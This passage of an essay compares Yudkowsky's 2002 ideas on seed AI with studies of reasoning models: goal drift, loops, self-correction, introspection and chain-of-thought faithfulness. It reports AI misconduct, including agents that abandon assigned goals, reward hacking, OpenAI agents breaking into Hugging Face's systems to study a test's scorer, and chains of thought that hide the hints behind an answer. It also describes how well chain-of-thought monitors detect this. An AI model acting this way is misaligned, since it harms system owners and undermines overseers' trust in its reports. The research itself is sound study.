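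The researchers also tried asking. They added an instruction to R1's prompt to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Switching words fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 per response, and accuracy slipped to 72.4 per cent. By Yudkowsky's test, a goal is real only if it changes decisions and actions, and this one barely did. R1's switching looks more like a habit from training than something that it adjusts to suit its instructions. (The opposite fault, thinking too long about easy questions, is also common enough that *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) scores the two together.)

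### Holding a goal through a long task

Agents work on longer tasks than a mathematics problem, so they have more opportunities to lose track of the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in four models from 2024, which played a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. One test comes close to checking Yudkowsky's rule directly. The agent's final goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but as a step towards that goal it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. After that, profit no longer served any purpose, and the agent was supposed to replace its high-emission shares with cleaner ones.

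The researchers looked for early signs of what they call intrinsification, where an AI keeps pursuing a means to a goal after that means has stopped serving the goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though after the longest profit phases it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it should have. In general, the agents were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

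Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the original instruction was too far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone was not the main cause. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random strings. The more of these strings the record contained, the more the agents failed to act on their goal, which suggests that they were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

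A causal goal system would use its past actions as evidence about what works, but would have no reason to repeat an action just because it had taken it before. A language model learns in pretraining to continue whatever text it receives. When the model acts as an agent, that text includes both its instruction and a record of its own actions, and the two can favor different next actions.

Newer models resist this better, but not reliably. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with seven newer models or model versions. This time the final goal was profit, and worried stakeholders sent messages pressing the agent to invest in cleaner companies. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 rounds. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and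 Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking mostly continued to drift. The models that wrote a chain of thought did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with thinking, usually identified the right goal but did not follow it fully.

In a related test, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 rounds as a temporary aim, then continued for 10 more before another model took over. By then the goal was profit. Most of the models identified this goal and put new money into profitable companies. But they kept the old low-emission shares, even though the instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold all the old shares within 10 rounds.

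Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself after 15 rounds of profit-seeking, rewriting the agent's standing instructions to ask for low emissions but leaving its record unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept seeking profit. With thinking switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the new goal. The chain of thought was the main difference between the two versions of Claude, so writing one probably helped the model compare its instructions with what it had been doing.

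Thinking did not help everywhere, though. In the researchers' second simulation, the agent had to put insured patients first in an emergency room queue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking was one of only two newer models that drifted under ordinary pressure. But most of the models recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini than they had in the stock market simulation. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is an easier task. They ran each experiment only 5 or 10 times, so small differences between models don't mean much.

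### Passing the test without doing the task

In goal drift, an agent moves away from a goal that its instructions state correctly, whereas in reward hacking, the test doesn't fully measure what the developers wanted. Suppose they want a program that sorts any list, but the answer checker tries it on only three lists. A program that merely stores the three sorted lists will pass. If the model happens to write one, training makes similar programs more likely, whether or not the model represents the checker.

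This is the problem of the wrong key again. Developers reward passing the test because a program that passes normally works. The stored lists are a special case in which the program passes without doing what the developers want. The trick would have no value in a causal goal system whose final goal is working software, but if the final goal were passing the test, it would have as much value as an honest solution, and perhaps more because it takes less work.

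Some recent agents appear to reason explicitly about the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Information about a scorer has no obvious value in itself, but it is useful to an agent pursuing a passing score. The attack therefore looks like a subgoal in Yudkowsky's sense, serving an end that nobody intended.

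The incident is better evidence that agents can pursue an unintended goal through intermediate steps than it is evidence of where that goal came from. Training may have taught these agents to pursue reward as a goal, but METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The agents could also have taken the goal from the task itself, because a test makes a passing score an explicit target.

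### Goal-directed deliberation or learned patterns?

One can read all this as goal-directed deliberation. The chain that recounted the binary digits of 66666 kept working until its two answers agreed. GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal even though its record was full of the wrong behaviour, which is hard to explain if it was only continuing a pattern. Like the adding machine that reaches 67 from different numbers, it took different actions in different circumstances and reached the same end.

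On the other reading, the models have learned patterns that usually serve the goal. A model writes "alternatively" because such words often came before a success in training, and an agent keeps buying certain shares because it has bought them before. This explains why switching was so hard to change by instruction, and why several agents could name the right goal while leaving the wrong shares in the portfolio. A system can state a goal correctly without actually having that goal, just as a programmer can label something a goal without making it one.

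A habit that sometimes looks pointless may still serve a goal. Yudkowsky's example is people who always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, even when they expect no delay. They can't foresee everything that might go wrong, and missing a flight is much worse than waiting, so the habit is worthwhile over many trips. A model that checks an obviously correct sum might be following an equally sensible policy. People also keep investments they should sell and continue with plans that no longer make sense, but we don't conclude from this that they have no goals.

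The evidence supports the first reading for some models in some settings. GPT-5.1 passed nearly every version of the stock-market test, while Qwen3-235B often followed its record instead of its instructions. But these tests offered only two goals, and the right action was usually clear. They also changed the agent's goal or its record far more than its beliefs about what its actions would achieve.

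Yudkowsky argues that in goal-oriented cognition, actions depend on both goals and beliefs. A mind that wants a wet sponge will put it in water, but if it believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire. Researchers could run a similar test in the stock market by telling an agent with a low-emissions goal that a coal company whose shares it holds has switched entirely to solar power. An agent that works from its goal should keep the shares, while one that has only learned to sell coal shares would sell them anyway.

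## Can reasoning models monitor and redirect their own thinking?

A system can keep the right goal and still spend its time on unproductive thoughts. To avoid this, it has to observe its own thinking and change course when something is wrong. Yudkowsky gave two examples. In one, an AI hears the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and works out that its reasoning is repeating. In the other, the imagined AI Aisa learns which of its internal processes produce useful thoughts and gives them more computing power.

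Monitoring and redirecting one's own thinking involves several abilities that can look alike. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418 instead of 408. If it writes "Wait, let me check" and then copies out 418 again, it hasn't checked anything. If it writes that 418 is wrong but uses 418 in the next line anyway, it has detected the error without acting on it. To act on it, the model must replace the bad result and everything that relied on it. If the model checked because it could predict that it often gets products of this size wrong, it was also using a model of itself.

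### The liar paradox

Yudkowsky expected a reflective AI to loop at first when it considered the sentence "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. After a few rounds, the AI would notice the repetition and think about it. It would sort its earlier thoughts into two classes and show that each class leads to the other, which would prove that the loop never ends. He added that an AI without this ability might loop forever, and that nobody would know whether an AI would really work this way until someone tried it.

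The proof is short in symbols. Let $x$ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The liar says that

$$x = 1 - x,$$

which neither value satisfies. Re-evaluating the sentence turns 0 into 1 and 1 back into 0, so two steps always return to the start.

A language model has probably read many discussions of the liar paradox and can give the standard answer without looping at all. A harder test uses statements that go in a circle but aren't paradoxical. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives an example with three speakers. A says that B's statement is true. B says that C's is false. C says that A's is false and B's is true. Exactly one answer is consistent, with A and B true and C false. But suppose someone guesses that all three are false and keeps re-evaluating them together. Writing the values in the order A, B, C, they get

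$$000 \to 010 \to 111 \to 100 \to 010 \to \dots$$

and never reach the answer. Seven of the eight possible starting guesses end in this loop, and the eighth is the solution itself. A mind that noticed itself going round and declared a paradox would therefore be wrong. It has to go on to the proof, and consider every case.

Bae gave 56 larger puzzles of this kind to four open models trained to follow instructions. Each puzzle had a twin with constants in place of the references that made it circular, and both had the same answer. The models wrongly called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the twins. They answered 32 per cent of the circular puzzles correctly and 72 per cent of the twins.

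Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. A third version stated the same conditions as plain constraints, without mentioning truth. The models did even worse on it, getting only 18 per cent right, but they called it inconsistent much less often. They seem to treat circular claims about truth as a sign of contradiction, a rule of thumb that happens to be right for the liar paradox.

A correct answer to the liar proves little. One of the four models, Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled every version of the liar correctly, and also correctly labelled "This sentence is true" as something that could be either true or false. But it mislabelled all eight versions of "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false". That claim contradicts itself, so it is false, and calling it false leads to no further contradiction. None of the four was a reasoning model, and a model that wrote out all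 the cases might do much better.

### Why reasoning models get stuck

Reasoning models fall into loops even without a paradox to set them off. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They tested open models on AIME problems. At low temperature, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to imitate R1 looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and the version with 32 billion weights looped in 37 per cent. Another small model looped in 30 per cent, while the larger model it was trained to imitate looped in only 4 per cent. Harder problems generally caused more looping.

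In one chain, a small model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake about divisibility by 11 and ran into a contradiction. It then restarted the analysis several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time. The model evidently detected that something was wrong, because it kept restarting. But nothing in the chain compared one attempt with the next, which is how Yudkowsky's AI gets out of the liar paradox.

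Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning can produce such behaviour. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the writer restarts with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the one step that makes progress. If the model can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is the right one, it divides the remaining probability among them, so that each gets

$$\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each step forwards has a probability of 0.14, while restarting has 0.3. A model that always picks the most likely option will therefore restart every time, even though the writer of the examples did so less than a third of the time. Raising the temperature helps the model escape, but it doesn't help it identify the right step, so its chains stay longer than necessary. Each time the model repeats a passage, it also assigns a higher probability to continuing it.

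Long chains of thought seem to make models more likely to get stuck repeating statements. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause looping, including long divisions, truth-teller puzzles and logical paradoxes. Models of every kind sometimes got stuck repeating digits, but repeated statements were mostly a problem for reasoning models.

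| Model | Statement loops without reasoning training or thinking | Statement loops with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The two Qwen models are compared with the base model, and each of the others is compared with the same model when thinking is switched off. A model with 7 billion weights that imitates R1 did far worse than any of these, at 44.9 per cent.

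The words people take as signs of reflection often come just before these loops. Duan and colleagues found that "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent, and that the network's attention concentrates on earlier uses of the same words. A typical warning sign is "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try ...". The sentences start to repeat in meaning before they repeat in wording.

The network's internal activity also changes. Simple classifiers that read this activity could distinguish looping passages from normal ones with an accuracy of about 99 per cent or more. The researchers then turned one classifier into an alarm that runs while the model writes. Depending on the model, it caught 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 36 to 51 sentences in advance. It also went off in 24 to 34 per cent of normal chains. So an outside program can often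 detect from the network's activity that a loop is coming, but the model doesn't use that information to escape the loop.

The best commercial models in this test very rarely repeated statements. Their low loop rates could mean that they notice when they are going in circles, or that they are better at finding the next step and so have less need to notice.

### Does reflection correct mistakes?

Loops are an extreme case. More often, a model reaches an answer, writes that it should double-check, and continues for a while. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined this in eight reasoning models, ranging from one with 7 billion weights to a later version of R1. They collected 3,427 chains from each model on five sets of mathematics problems and had a language model mark every place where a chain arrived at a possible answer. Human checkers agreed with 94 per cent of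 the marks in a sample.

When the models reflected between one answer and the next, they kept the same answer over 90 per cent of the time. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of these reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text written after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the models' tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures slightly understate the value of reflection. Most first answers were already right, so a good check should have confirmed them. If reflection raises a model's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent, it has corrected a net one in ten of the wrong first answers. The figures also leave out corrections a model makes before its first complete answer. The "aha moment" came at such a point, as do many changes of approach in long chains.

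Reflection may help a model more in its training data than in its own answers. Kang's group took reasoning chains that had reached the correct answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them off at the answer's first through sixth appearances. They trained two ordinary chat models on each set, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on the chains with the most reflection scored about 4.05 points higher than those trained on the chains with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that reflective chains show a model several ways to solve the same problem. On this view, training on reflective chains can make a model better at solving problems without teaching it to reflect usefully.

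Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE*. They tested five open reasoning models on two hard test sets and compared the first solution in each chain with the alternatives that followed. Among the cases where the first and later solutions were not both right, the later ones corrected a wrong answer in 0.9 to 7.1 per cent and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 13.0 to 21.2 per cent.

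This conflicts with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because Jiang's group looked at whole alternative solutions, whereas Kang's group counted every later appearance of an answer, including quick checks. A fresh attempt has more room for new mistakes than a quick check. Both groups agree that later reasoning rarely corrects a wrong answer.

### Detecting an error and acting on it

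A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply begins with "The answer is 3". The error is the same, so a model that corrects the user but not itself must have the necessary knowledge.

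Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of users' errors but only 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of $1 - 0.28/0.80 = 65$ per cent. The 14 open models tested, none of them a reasoning model, averaged 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4 per cent.

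Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without any training. A person says "wait" because they have noticed something, but here the researcher supplied the word and the model then found the error. The word makes a correction a likely continuation, and the model can often produce one. Writing "wait" therefore doesn't prove that a model has detected an error, but it may help the model detect one in the next few sentences.

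The training examples seem to be the cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in several collections of them. The typical example contained none of these words in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of chains written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. The difference in training examples would explain why reasoning models correct themselves more readily, without assuming that they have a new ability to detect errors.

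The blind spot is easiest to see with planted errors, many of which are very simple. When Tsui took natural errors that models had made and presented them as a user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent, so they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise most of these errors.

Reasoning models have more practice at correcting themselves, but they too can notice a problem without dealing with it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models accurately identified unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning, even with an explicit hint to recover. Larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at ignoring a short, irrelevant thought.

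Jiang and colleagues tested even more directly whether a model acts on a detected error. They told Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error, so any failure to fix it was a failure to act rather than to detect. They distinguished real corrections from fake ones, in which the model changes the wording but keeps relying on the faulty reasoning. When the model was on its first solution, 67.1 per cent of its responses were real corrections and 32.4 per cent were fake. In later solutions, 64.2 per cent were fake and the model refused to correct the error in another 31.1 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for real corrections.

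One reason may be that the error has spread by then. Jiang's group mapped the errors in each chain as trees, with each mistake branching into those it caused. Correcting the original mistake slowed the spread considerably, even after it had led to others, but correcting a later one did little because the original kept causing more. Yudkowsky's design would track what each belief relies on, so that doubt about an assumption would extend to every belief that depends on it. A reasoning model has no such record unless it writes one in its chain of thought or reconstructs one from the text.

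A small model can sometimes find the original mistake. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights looked for a single planted error in simple arithmetic and equations. It often identified the first wrong step, but sometimes pointed to a much later one. Training can also make models better at correcting errors. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains models using their own critiques and rewards for good reflection. This improved accuracy and the quality of corrections, but models with 1.5 billion weights gained little. There was also a risk that a model would become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

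### Signs of correctness inside the network

Researchers can look for detection without relying on what a model writes. They use a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents this activity at some point in the text, a simple probe calculates

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

and predicts "correct" when $s$ is above zero. The researchers choose $w$ and $b$ using answers that they have already marked. Hu and colleagues report that probes of this kind can read the correctness of a model's answer from particular layers, and that this information is closely related to the model's reflection. Other researchers found directions in the network's activity that make a model reflect more or less when they push along them.

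Bae's experiment shows where such a signal can fail. He fitted probes to simple arithmetic claims, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", then applied them at the end of each puzzle question, before the model began to answer. He measured how often a puzzle whose answer was "true" scored higher than one whose answer was "false", where guessing would give 50 per cent. For the puzzles without a circle the figure was 69 to 85 per cent, depending on the model, but for the circular ones it was 44 to 51. So the probes detected the answer only when the model could work it out step by step. Only two of the four models had a weaker signal on circular puzzles that they wrongly called inconsistent. The probe results therefore differed between the two kinds of puzzle but didn't reliably predict individual mistakes.

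A probe shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may not use it, and the classifier that reads it is not part of the model. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is at most a sensory binding between one part of the network and the quality of its answer.

Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. When a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 80 per cent, for example, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, but much less closely after further training. Both results predate reasoning models. A well-calibrated estimate is closer to a self-model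 than a probe is, because the model itself produces it. But to pass Yudkowsky's test for beliefs, the estimate has to affect what the model does next, for example by making it check the answers it is least sure of.

### How long should a model think?

Aisa's most useful ability is deciding where to use computing power. For a reasoning model, the nearest equivalent is deciding how many tokens to write. To decide well, the model must predict how much more thinking would improve its chance of success. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and writing another thousand tokens subtracts 0.1. On an easy problem, those tokens might raise the chance of success from 97.0 to 97.5 per cent, which is worth $0.005 \times 10 = 0.05$ points, so the model should stop. On a hard problem, they might raise it from 40 to 50 per cent, which is worth $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ point, so the model should continue.

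Reasoning models adjust their effort to some extent. Hu and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues, who found that a model's early layers distinguish hard problems from easy ones and that the model reflects more or less deeply as a result. But the adjustment often goes wrong. Shojaee and colleagues found that models write more as problems get harder, then less on the hardest ones, even with plenty of tokens left. Palod and colleagues found that the length of a chain of thought often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how much computation it needs.

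Models also overthink easy problems. Kang's group found that on the easier problem sets, models reached their first answer early and then kept reflecting. On the harder sets, they reached it late and reflected less. By the calculation above, they should do nearly the opposite, because rechecking can correct more errors when the first answer is often wrong. The researchers added a program that stops the chain once a few plausible answers have appeared, depending on the question. It saved 24.5 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9 per cent. A model that could predict how little its own rechecking achieves could have saved many of those tokens without the program.

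Even well-adjusted effort wouldn't show that a network has a self-model, because training can teach it to write more when a problem has certain features. Aisa would have to observe what its extra thinking had achieved in the past and change its policy based on that.

### Does a model have a model of itself?

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the most direct experiments on self-observation in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first found a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, for example by comparing the network's activity on text in capital letters with its activity on the same text in ordinary type. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. When he added the capital-letters pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to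 loudness or shouting. In successful trials, the model had not yet written anything about the concept when it said it noticed something, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported an injection when there was none, so the successes weren't lucky guesses. The model didn't notice injections that were too weak, and its responses became confused when they were too strong.

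In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state.

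Lindsey's experiments are good evidence that a model can sometimes detect a state of its own network. But the state was artificial, and the model only had to report it. Aisa would also have to predict which of its processes will help with a given problem, and then use them more. The experiments did not test this.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sets a much higher standard and explicitly connects it with seed AI. The paper starts from John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build copies of themselves. He concluded that such a machine needs a part that does the building and a tape that describes the whole machine. Zhang and colleagues argue that, similarly, a program capable of complete self-improvement must be able to recover an adequate description of itself, simulate how it runs, and use the simulation to decide what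 to change. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that programs with access to their own description exist. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change will be an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues read the evidence as showing that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can monitor some of what it does, but nobody has shown that it can recover a full enough description of its own weights and how they operate. The researchers present this as an assessment of current designs, since it doesn't follow from the theorem alone. They also point out that most attempts at self-improvement soon level off, and that earlier language models often did worse after revising their answers without outside feedback.

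Aisa wouldn't have to meet this standard. Yudkowsky asked only that it observe some of its rules of thumb, predict their results and act on the predictions. A person can do the same without a description of their own neurons. The standard matters more for the later stage of seed AI, when the machine redesigns itself.

Yudkowsky also asked what would entitle Aisa to say "I" instead of "Aisa". He answered that, for Aisa, modelling itself must differ in practice from modelling a similar AI, which he called Aileen. Aisa can only predict what Aileen will do, but it can decide what it will do itself. It can also make plans whose early steps are worthwhile only if it carries out the later ones. The models in Tsui's experiment did treat their own words differently from someone else's, but they were less likely to correct mistakes in their own.

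## Does deliberation need words, and do the written words do the thinking?

Aisa, the AI that Yudkowsky imagined, has to be able to inspect its own thoughts, but he did not think it would need to put them into words. People turn many of their thoughts into sentences even when nobody is listening. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky asked whether intelligence requires this or whether it is an accident of human evolution, and concluded that a machine could probably deliberate without sentences and might learn human language only much later. Reasoning models, by contrast, learned language first, and their developers then trained them to reason in it.

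### The argument of 2002

Yudkowsky suggested that human ancestors developed thought and language together, as two related abilities. Both combine concepts to change mental imagery, thought in one's own mind and language in someone else's. Other animals easily learn to connect a signal with an action or a state of the world. He guessed that they find it hard to hold an abstract concept in mind when nothing present fits it, and then attach it to something they meet later. Thought and language both depend on this ability. For example, someone who hears that there is a snake in the shed keeps the concept of a snake in mind on the way there, ready to apply it to what they find.

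If language and thought evolved together, human thought may have come to rely on parts of language. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts, and grammar shows which animal did what. A mind has to keep track of this even when it isn't speaking. Relying on only a few such features would have been enough to make inner speech a fixed part of human intelligence, though the inner voice itself could still be a useless by-product.

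Yudkowsky warned AI builders not to assume that inner speech is useless. It might turn thoughts into something like a sensory experience, which is easier to observe and remember. The machinery that turns other people's sentences into imagery might do the same for a person's own thoughts. People might also understand themselves partly with the abilities they use to understand other people's speech.

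From this he concluded that humans can't separate language from intelligence, but that someone designing a mind from scratch could. An AI could work directly with structures of concepts if its design provided in some other way what human thought gets from language. It would still need to represent its thoughts in a form it could inspect, and to mark which concept applies to what. The programmers might have to record the AI's thoughts and translate them for human readers. The AI could learn conversation much later, as another skill, although he expected people to attempt it as early as possible because it is so attractive.

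The claim that a mind could work without words is hard to refute, because if a wordless machine failed, its designer might simply have overlooked something that human thought gets from language. Neuroscience gives the claim some support. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites brain-imaging studies in which the regions for understanding and producing language stayed largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. But people in such studies normally learned a language long before they were scanned, so the results don't show that a mind could learn to reason without one.

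### Language first, reasoning second

Yudkowsky's guess about the order was wrong. Language models had been writing fluent prose for years by the time OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, say that reasoning models imitate "thinking out loud", then test and improve the resulting lines of argument. They argue that a system can learn reasoning as a behaviour by copying and refining what successful reasoners do, without the prior grasp of concepts that many philosophers and some computer scientists had believed human-level reasoning requires. They consider the result a real but brittle form of reasoning.

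In the 2002 argument, language is a faculty that a mind either has or lacks. The argument omits that written language is also an enormous record of people's reasoning, including proofs, worked examples and arguments. A machine that learns to predict this text gets a lot of material for a chain of thought before anyone rewards it for a correct answer.

This order also seems to remove the need for a translator. Yudkowsky expected programmers to have to decode an AI's thoughts, whereas anyone who speaks the language can read a chain of thought. But the text helps an observer only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the answer. A model could work out its answer silently and then write a plausible argument for it, as people sometimes rationalise a decision they have already made.

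### Do models report what influenced them?

One way to test whether the written steps matter is to change them and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could often still reach the right answer. This suggests that the written steps sometimes contribute little to the answer, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that silently corrects a planted mistake will also answer correctly. The problem's difficulty also matters. On the difficult mathematics problems Bogdan's group used, replacing a single sentence could change the final answer.

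Another test is to plant a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers A when the prompt adds that a professor favours A. The hint must have made the difference, so researchers check whether the chain mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, DeepSeek's ordinary model described that influence 7 per cent of the time. R1, its reasoning model, did so 59 per cent of the time, but still left it out in about two cases out of five.

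Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* reports an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logical puzzles to R1. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address the conflict, while a helpful hint fits the working and needs no comment. If so, the rate at which a model mentions hints reflects the researchers' choice of hints as much as the model's general honesty.

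Chains can be unfaithful without any planted hint. A model asked whether one river is longer than another, and then asked the same question with the rivers swapped, may answer yes both times and give a different argument for each answer. At least one of those arguments can't be what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such contradictions on standard test questions. Reasoning models' chains were generally more faithful than those of other models, but still not entirely faithful.

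Researchers disagree about what follows from these results. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain leaving out a hint is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because counting the omission as unfaithful assumes that everything a network computes could be written as a neat step-by-step account.

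The reply is persuasive because human inner speech would probably also fail a test that required it to mention every influence. In Yudkowsky's light bulb example, someone who pictures a triangular bulb takes several mental steps in under a second and could report very few of them. For a human observer, it matters more whether the chain of thought leaves out something important than whether it mentions every influence.

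### When the model needs the chain

METR argued along these lines in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It started from Anthropic tests that gave Claude models very hard questions along with clues to the answers. One clue was supposed grading code that accepted only answer A. A model can take in such a clue without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect its chain of thought to mention the clue. METR wanted to know what happens when the model has to work to understand the clue.

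METR wrote 131 clues ranging from trivial to complex. It tested each model on the clues in isolation, without letting it write any steps, and classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model solved it no more than about 1 per cent of the time. All three of the original Anthropic clues that METR tested were trivial by this measure. METR then attached the clues to difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, keeping only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue.

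METR also distinguished between a model admitting that it used a clue and showing the work the clue required. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes in its chain that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, and later adds 7 to reach 23. The chain gives a false source for the calculation, but a reader can follow every step.

The models were unreliable even on complex clues under the strict standard, which requires the chain to acknowledge the clue. They almost never failed the looser standard, which also accepts a chain that shows the model's working. In 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with clues that required a chain, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its working.

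This result is less surprising than it looks. If a model can't use a clue without writing, something about the clue has to appear in what it writes. It didn't have to be in a form people could read, but in the experiment it nearly always was. The models were also following an unnatural prompt that pushed them to use the clues. Without that prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time.

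METR then tested whether an observer could recognise clue use without knowing about the clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the answer. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the runs that did not. These are excellent figures, but a detector of rare behaviour needs a very low rate of false alarms. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and also flag

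$$0.038 \times 9{,}900 \approx 376$$

innocent runs, so almost four out of five alarms would be false.

Each token a transformer writes lets its next pass build on an earlier result. When a task is too long for the network to do without writing out steps, much of the computation therefore depends on the written words. The words are a poor guide to influences that the network can absorb in one pass, because it does not need to write those down. This mechanism does not settle whether the intermediate results have to be words.

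### Feeding the thought back without a word

In latent reasoning, a model carries out several steps in its internal activity without writing them down. The method that Hao and colleagues developed, called Coconut, makes a small change to the usual procedure. Normally the last layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, $h$, which serves only to pick the next token. A choice from 50,000 tokens carries at most

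$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits},$$

while the list itself can hold far more. Coconut skips the choice and feeds the list straight back in as the next input.

If the question consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $e(x)$ is the list of numbers that normally represents token $x$, then after three latent steps the network's input is

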